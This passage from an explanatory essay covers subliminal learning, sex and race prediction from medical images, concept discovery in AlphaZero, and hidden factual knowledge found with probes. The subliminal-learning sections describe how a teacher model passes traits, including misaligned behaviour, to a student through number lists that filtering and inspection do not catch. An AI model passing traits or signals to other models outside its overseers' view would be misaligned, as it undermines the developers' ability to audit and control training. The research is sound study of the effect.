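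The effect also appears in a language model, though less cleanly. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to memorise 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students of the same architecture trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the strings got 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out strings right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These experiments all used artificial data, and nobody has yet shown how much memorised information leaks between large models trained on ordinary text. If it does leak, leaving private records out of the student's training data would not be enough to stop the student from learning them. This also matters to developers who distil a model after unlearning.

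The smallest probabilities seem to matter for this kind of transfer. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the lowest entries in each soft label to zero, students recovered fewer of the held-out labels. When they removed all the inputs of one class from the training data, the student could still recover some of that class's labels, much as Hinton's student could recognise 3s, but removing the class's entries from the soft labels ruined its performance on that class. They suggest that the common practice of keeping only a teacher's few most probable answers may prevent this transfer, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the practice can strengthen the transfer of a teacher's preferences through unrelated text.

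## Traits passed between models through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues, from Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI, reported this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a language model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this fine-tuned copy, the student, output "owl" far more often than before. The effect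 was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights, it appeared for only some animals.

Training on lists of numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model generated them, so the experiment needs a control. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats, collecting 2,000 answers from each model. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose cats 2.9% of the time, while a student trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats chose them 91.1% of the time.

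Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data. They read the number lists, asked language models to classify them, and put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes the signals as invisible to normal filtering or inspection. Training on number lists also transmitted misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Most of the traits tested were much simpler, though, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers name this as a limitation.

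### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the content of the training data might not matter. It applies when student and teacher start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T, for any reason. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs x, and its loss is half the average squared difference:

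L(θ) = ½ E‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + Δ_T)‖².

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output and E is the average over the inputs. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ_T, the teacher's outputs differ from the original ones by about JΔ_T. The gradient of the student's loss at θ₀ is therefore −E[JᵀJ]Δ_T. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so one step of size η changes the student's weights by

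Δ_S = η E[JᵀJ] Δ_T.

The inner product of the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η E‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0,

because an average of squares cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change left its outputs on those inputs the same. If the teacher's change was itself a small training step on some task, then the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task, to a first approximation. This holds whatever the inputs are.

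For example, suppose a network with two weights has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's weights change by (0.3, −0.1), and the student trains on the single input (1, 2). The teacher's output on that input rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). The student's second weight rises although the teacher's fell, but the inner product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. If the student trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1), its weights change by (0.015, −0.005), exactly in the teacher's direction. Varied inputs therefore transmit more of the teacher's change than a narrow set does.

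The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It applies to a single small step, but real training takes many steps, and J changes along the way. If the student starts from different weights, the approximation fails and the inner product can be negative. A student trained on text sees only words sampled from the teacher's probabilities, after a filter has removed some of them. The theorem also guarantees only the direction of the student's change, not its size, so the gain could be too small to notice.

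There is also a more basic gap between the theorem and the owl experiment, where the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. Its weights haven't changed, so Δ_T is zero. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect from teachers fine-tuned to have a preference, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

### Learning digits from outputs that are not class scores

A simpler experiment, also from Cloud and colleagues, matches the theorem's assumptions better. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran it 100 times with different random seeds. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs also change, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

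The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on images of random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It classifies real digits correctly 55% of the time on average (range 26% to 76%), compared with about 10% for guessing. Unlike Hinton's student, which never saw a 3 but could learn from soft labels, this one trains on neither digits nor class scores.

Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's reasoning holds over many steps. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, and their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from every step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its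 digit accuracy fell to 10%. This was partly expected, because they had removed whatever would, to a first approximation, improve classification. Still, it shows that the small, steady agreement was necessary and that the effects the theorem ignores were not enough on their own.

Li and colleagues found that the shared starting point was essential in their version of this experiment. Students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Training only the hidden layers gave 73%. The student never trains its class outputs, so they probably work only because its hidden layers come to resemble the teacher's, which were fitted to nearly the same outputs. Random noise also transmitted more than real images of digits, as the example with two weights would suggest.

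### Which numbers transmit the preference

Researchers studying text first asked which parts of the data matter. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in a space with only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be independent. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher prompted to love owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often will also become more likely to say "owl".

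Zur and colleagues tested this link without fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23, its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists written by the teacher that loved that animal.

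But entanglement does not fully explain the transfer. Zur and colleagues stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should have excluded unlikely tokens such as "087", yet the success rate for owls fell only to about 28%, from 60%. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) removed entangled tokens from the training data and the preference still transferred. An informal check on a small Llama model, described in the blog post *was it owl a dream*, suggests that a prompt about an animal makes all the number tokens more likely or less likely together. If so, some supposedly entangled numbers may just be the ones that ranked highest by chance. The blogger spent one night on the work and calls it inconclusive.

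Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different set of tokens, called divergent tokens. These occur at the few points in a list where teachers that love different animals would write different digits. A teacher that loves cats might write 4 where one that loves owls would write 7. When the researchers left these positions out of the student's training, the effect disappeared. This makes sense, because positions where all the teachers agree cannot show which teacher wrote the list. The result identifies where the information is, but doesn't explain why learning to write a 4 makes a student favour cats.

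### How a prompt becomes a change in the student

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that steering vectors explain the transfer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed one for each animal by averaging the difference in activations with and without a prompt to love that animal. The student acquired almost none of the preference when they removed this vector from the teacher's activations as it generated numbers, but did acquire the preference when they added the vector instead of using the prompt.

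Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the animal's vector had a larger effect on the original model's favourite animal (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and none of those preferences transferred.

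This partly closes the gap in the theorem. Always adding the same vector to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing the layer's biases, which are weights. A prompt that acts like a steering vector therefore acts roughly like a small change to the teacher's weights, which is the type of change the theorem covers. The account is incomplete, because adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model does not reproduce the whole preference, and the effect is much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, another open model.

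Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. The students learned these too, as measured by their activations and by how well they predicted the teacher's text, but they showed no recognisable trait. A student can therefore learn a change that has no everyday description, and the change counts as an "owl preference" only when the vector happens to affect answers about animals.

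Other evidence suggests that even a specific trait doesn't transfer alone. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested, across 30 colours, whether a teacher's preference for one colour also made its student more likely to name others. Preferences for related colours rose together in clusters, particularly early in training, and then grew more distinct.

### The LoRA criticism

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile and depends on how the student is fine-tuned. They trained students of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists each and varied the rank of the LoRA addition, which sets how many weights fine-tuning can adjust. These are the shares of answers that named the teacher's animal when training and testing used the same system prompt:

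| LoRA rank | Wolf | Cat | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 39.0% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.3% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 1.4% | 71.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 1.8% | 6.5% |

The effect rises and then falls as the rank increases, with a different peak for each animal. It disappears when fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, which happens to work well for cats.

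Some students named the animal less often than the model did before fine-tuning. For example, the rate for the wolf student at rank 2 fell from 8.9% to 1.0%. Training on numbers evidently changes these answers for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference, so the untuned model is a poor baseline. A student trained at the same rank on numbers from a neutral teacher would be a better baseline.

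The system prompt matters as much as the rank. The students trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. With an empty prompt at testing, the best wolf student fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the effect returned. The preference therefore seems to be tied to words that appeared in both training and testing. Other wording can make it much stronger, as when a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT was used in both training and testing and the wolf student reached 97.9% at rank 8.

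These results make subliminal learning look less like a general property of distillation, but calling it an "artifact" is probably too strong. Nief and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.0002, and a rate that works at one rank may be too high or too low at another. Results for the same model and animal also vary a lot between laboratories. Li and colleagues got 91% for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, while the highest figure for cats in the table is 39%. Even if subliminal learning worked only with LoRA, it would still matter in practice, because fine-tuning services often use LoRA. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service works, so outsiders can't tell whether Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results depended on LoRA.

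Later work partly confirms and partly contradicts the criticism. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo, another open model. But they found it in Llama with LoRA, where Nief and colleagues saw almost none. The two groups also disagree about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Nief and colleagues got the effect even with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result and got the effect only with optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight.

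*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used a larger dataset of 100,000 number lists and a newer model, Qwen3-VL. On average, training made the teacher's preferred answer about 48 times more probable at LoRA rank 8 and about 31 times more probable at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of the cat-preferring teacher also generated cats more often than the original model did. Measuring probability instead of counting replies explains some of the difference from Nief and colleagues' results, because an answer can become 31 times more probable and still be too rare to appear in a count. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. LoRA therefore seems to make the effect easier to produce in chat models without being required in general.

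### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists transmitted a trait mostly when the student and teacher had the same base model. This fits both the theorem and the steering-vector account, since different models represent the same concept in different directions. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding OLMo's steering vectors to OLMo while it predicted numbers that Qwen had written under a matching prompt. The vectors made OLMo's predictions worse.

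Traits can also pass between model families, though more weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training, while the Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one random seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. Natural language seems to carry traits between model families more readily than numbers do, perhaps because it retains some meaning that any model can use.

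*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied what teacher and student had in common and found that transfer does not require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. The theorem covers only models that share starting weights, so it is consistent with this result but cannot explain every case. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from another model family, but they cannot remove it this way.

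### Who can read the numbers, and whether they contain knowledge

The number lists look meaningless to people and to models that simply read them. For most of the lists, though, Zur and colleagues could identify the animal by counting how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared. They needed the model's own probabilities to know which numbers to count. In this respect the lists resemble the encrypted page in the example of usable information, with the right model as something like the key. A student that shares the teacher's weights can use the information without anyone identifying it first.

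The student can also state its preference, since it names its favourite animal when asked. These experiments did not test whether it could say where the preference came from. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that models learn structure nobody has described. People can describe the trait, and in some models they can trace much of it to a single vector, but they still cannot explain in detail why a given digit pushes a student towards cats.

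Most of what passes between these models is better called a "trait" than "knowledge", because something like a liking for owls is neither true nor false. "Knowledge" fits the digit classifier better, because its answers can be right or wrong and many are right. Neither case is quite dark knowledge in Hinton's sense. As with dark knowledge, the information comes from the relative probabilities of different outputs, which a long list of sampled numbers reveals through their frequencies. But anyone can check the resemblances in a soft label against the animals themselves, whereas an extra "087" reflects only how one model happens to represent owls.

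## Comparisons with human experts: what models detect and people cannot explain

Experts have long studied photographs of the eye and chess positions, so it is more surprising when a model picks up something they miss there than when it picks up a preference for owls from a list of numbers. The model may have found structure that nobody has described. But the experts may never have practised the task, or the model may be relying on an accident of the data, like the watermark on the horse pictures. Comparing a model with experts is informative only if it helps to separate these explanations.

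### Sex from photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina and its blood vessels. Doctors have examined this part of the eye since the mid-1800s without noticing a reliable way to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. In two other groups of patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

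The result, published in 2018, surprised ophthalmologists, but Poplin and colleagues compared the networks with chance, not with doctors. The ophthalmologists in the study only inspected heat maps of the regions that mattered for each prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, but they do not show what information there was useful. They are also only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97, because they came from separate, smaller networks.

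Other groups have replicated the basic finding, usually with lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that a team of clinicians trained without writing any code. It had an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It classified 86.5% of those photographs correctly, and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. On the hospital's photographs, its accuracy was 85.4% where the fovea was healthy and 69.4% where it was diseased, which suggests that the network uses the fovea or something near it. It also correctly classified 77.0% of the UK Biobank photographs that had been too poor for specialists to grade. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80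 from fundus photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional retinal scans in a mixed clinical population.

An accident of one dataset therefore can't explain the whole effect, but a cue that correlates with patients' sex at every hospital could. Some ophthalmologists suggested, not very seriously, that the networks were detecting traces of mascara. Testing a network at another hospital would not expose a cue like that.

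### How well people do with a hint

The mascara idea appears in a letter by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, which also tested people directly. Their own network was right 82.9% of the time. To find out what it used, they covered small patches of 120 photographs and recorded how its score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs. They then looked through hundreds of photographs the network had classified correctly with high scores and noticed that the angles between the blood vessels leaving the disc differed between men and women.

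Dieck and colleagues taught this cue in an online quiz. Each participant got a short tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, which was better than guessing but far below the network. The best scored about 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The researchers concluded that the network uses further features that may be "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

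This conclusion may be right, but the quiz participants practised on only 50 photographs. Networks also do badly at this task when they have little data. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, lists an AUC of 0.97 for a network trained on almost 1.8 million photographs, 0.93 for one trained on 174,000, and 0.60 to 0.75 for four trained on about 1,700 to 3,300. Quiz participants also had little reason to try hard beyond a place on the leaderboard. The gap between them and the network therefore reflects differences in practice and probably motivation, as well as any difference in what they can perceive.

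### Turning heat maps into features that people can learn

In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to find features that people could then check without it. They trained the network to classify sex, studied its heat maps and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. When they measured these features in a separate set of photographs, nine of the differences held up, and five of those nine held up again in another new set. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

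The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training. Their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect, although this figure doesn't give the share of photographs they got right. They had therefore failed earlier at least partly because nobody had told them which visible differences to look for.

These five features no longer count as undescribed structure, but they came from a network with an AUC of only 0.73, trained on 3,306 photographs. Networks that reach 0.97 must either use other features as well or measure the same ones much more precisely. Measurements that people chose in advance also fall short of 0.97. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) cites an AUC of 0.779 in young adults from a combination of vessel angles, the shape and position of the optic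 disc, and colour. The difference between 0.78 and 0.97 roughly indicates how much remains undescribed, though the patients were not the same. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind these predictions elusive.

The 2025 study by Delavari and colleagues applied part of the same procedure to disease. It used 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar, so that the network could not easily use these to guess sex. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.75. Its heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. From this, the researchers suggested that women may be at greater risk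 of swelling in the central retina and men of abnormal new vessels.

They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. The 2023 study gives reason for caution, since nine of its 14 hypotheses failed one of the two checks. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue more broadly that scientists can learn from trained models by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning. The retinal work supports their argument where researchers have measured the proposed differences in new patients, because a heat map alone can only suggest ideas.

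### Race from medical images

The risk of an artefact is greater in a related case. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks can recognise patients' self-reported race in medical images, which clinical experts cannot do. The 2022 journal version, led by Judy Gichoya, reported AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays. The researchers checked whether the networks might be using an obvious substitute for race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each patient reached 0.61.

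Image quality did not explain the result either. The networks still did well when the researchers cropped the images, lowered their resolution or added noise, and even when they filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly recognise them as X-rays. This suggests that the information is spread across the image and does not depend on one visible part of the anatomy.

These controls show that particular factors can't explain the whole signal, but they don't show that it comes from the patient's body. Hospitals use different machines and settings, and if patients of different races tend to have their X-rays taken in different ways, the images will reflect those differences. William Lotter reported in 2024 that technical aspects of how X-rays are taken and processed influence race predictions in two widely used collections of chest X-rays. He attributed part of this influence to biases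 in the collections. His finding doesn't prove that the whole signal is an artefact, but it weakens the evidence for a bodily difference that doctors have overlooked. Self-reported race is also a social category, so there may be no single physical feature to find.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Chess avoids some of these problems. The rules and the position on the board determine the best move, so a model cannot infer it from a camera setting. Top players have also practised all their lives. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the likely result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves before the program chooses one.

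AlphaZero developed many familiar chess ideas by itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that human players lack.

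They first collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its network, separated by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. This was meant to select ideas that the program had learned late in training. For each position, the search supplied the best sequence of moves it had found and some worse ones. The researchers assumed that a concept explained the preference and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector v, a list with one number for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

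minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t.

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations at step t of the best sequence, and z_t⁻ is the corresponding list for a worse one. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives the concept's score in that position. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so the vector involves few activations. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition, so a solver must also exclude it. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

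Suppose a layer has three activations. Subtracting the activations for a worse sequence from those for the best one gives (2, 0, −2) at the first step and (1, −1, 1) at the second. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 1, so it favours the best sequence at both steps. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives −2 and 1, so it favours the worse one at the first step.

The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, and one position gives far fewer inequalities than that. Some vector will usually satisfy them even if no general idea lies behind the move, so most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept has to come from what the researchers did next.

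### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions in which the vector also favoured AlphaZero's best sequence. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network on fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions to match the final network's probabilities for each move, a form of distillation, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

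For the concepts the study reports in detail, students taught with matching positions improved much more than the controls. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from games between human grandmasters through the network. In the main layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from the human games spanned 7,857. They then rebuilt each concept vector twice, once from AlphaZero's directions and once from the same number of human directions. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's.

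Suppose the human directions are the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space, and AlphaZero's are the first and third. The vector (1, 0, 1) has an error of 1 when reconstructed from the human directions and 0 when reconstructed from AlphaZero's, so its novelty score is 1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

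This is a limited kind of novelty. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective and that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is also incomplete. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes an experiment in which pushing the network's activations along a concept vector could improve its choice of moves in puzzles about that concept. But the experiment used known concepts that people had labelled, so it supports the method in general more than any particular discovery.

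### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

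| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth change as +6, which would fit 7 of 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural move for White, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn could attack it by moving to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's move weakens the position of Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Provoking a pawn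 in this way is a known idea, but Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's way of combining it with the sacrifice may be new.

All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

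The experiment also had no control group. Players may have done better because they had learned to expect strange moves, or because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues raise the first possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for surprising moves anyway. The largest gain came from a player who started at zero and so could not have got worse. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's calculations in random positions and then taken the same test. The experiment with student networks included a control of this kind.

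Even if the teaching worked, it did not put the concepts into words. The players saw examples without labels, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. A player could learn a concept from the program and apply it, yet still be unable to state it. The retinal features are different because anyone can read the list and measure the vessels.

### Knowledge in the network and in the search

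It is also unclear which part of AlphaZero the concepts came from. The same problem arises in a challenge that AI safety researchers have discussed, which is to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. A very long list of rules such as "in case y, it's a good idea to do x" would be enough, even without an elegant theory. The person who proposed the challenge expected it to take at least ten person-years.

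One objection is that computation can take the place of knowledge. Suppose a program contains only the rules of Go and a training procedure, and trains for a million years before making a move. A human player knows more about Go than the program does at the start of training, but less by the end. One possible reply is to ask what the program knows at a particular stage of its computation. A stricter reply is to count something as known only if it is fairly easy to extract from the program's internal model. This is close to the idea of usable information, since computation can make information usable, whether by searching through moves from a chess position or by deciphering an encrypted page.

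For AlphaZero, the evidence points to both the network and the search. The researchers chose positions where two versions of the network disagreed without search, and the students learned by copying the network's probabilities alone. The concepts that passed the filters must therefore be at least partly in the network. But the search was used to compare good and bad sequences, and the grandmasters learned from its calculations. In the bishop puzzle, the network might favour the move because similar moves worked in training, or the search might have to find the queen sacrifice first. Running the network without search on each puzzle would help to show which explanation is right.

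The distinction matters for teaching because people cannot match the program's computing power. If the grandmasters learned anything lasting, they probably learned which unusual moves deserve a closer look. In AlphaZero, the network directs the search towards such moves.

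## Comparing what a model says with what its activations contain

AlphaZero outputs moves without explaining them, so researchers had to look for its concepts in its activations. A language model answers questions in words, so researchers can compare its answers with its activations. The two can differ on facts, when the model gives a wrong answer although its activations pick out the right one. They can also differ on methods, when the model solves a problem one way but gives an explanation that describes another.

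### Correct answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models contain more facts than they output. A single answer is a poor measure of this, because it can depend on chance or on how someone words the question. The researchers instead collected many plausible answers to each question and scored every one. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, K, by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one:

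K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to words. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it with the question. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

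One of the questions for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The six candidate answers give eight pairs.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
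| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones. K measures only the order of the scores. The highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe would classify all six answers as wrong.

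The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe, which they trained on other questions, gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

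In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it first once the researchers had added it to the list. The figure drops to 7.2% if the model must also give that answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is good because they measured something closer to recognition than to recall. The probe read activations that the model computed after the researchers had supplied the answer, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have extracted the answer from the model without already having it on a list.

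Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. The researchers used the probe to get these gains, so the gains do not show that the models use the same information when they answer.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it may succeed only because the wording of an answer reveals the result. Training the same probe on arbitrary labels shows how much it can learn by itself, and training a classifier on only the text shows how much the wording reveals. Testing on a new type of question makes it harder for the probe to rely on memorised patterns. None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information, so an intervention is still needed to test that.

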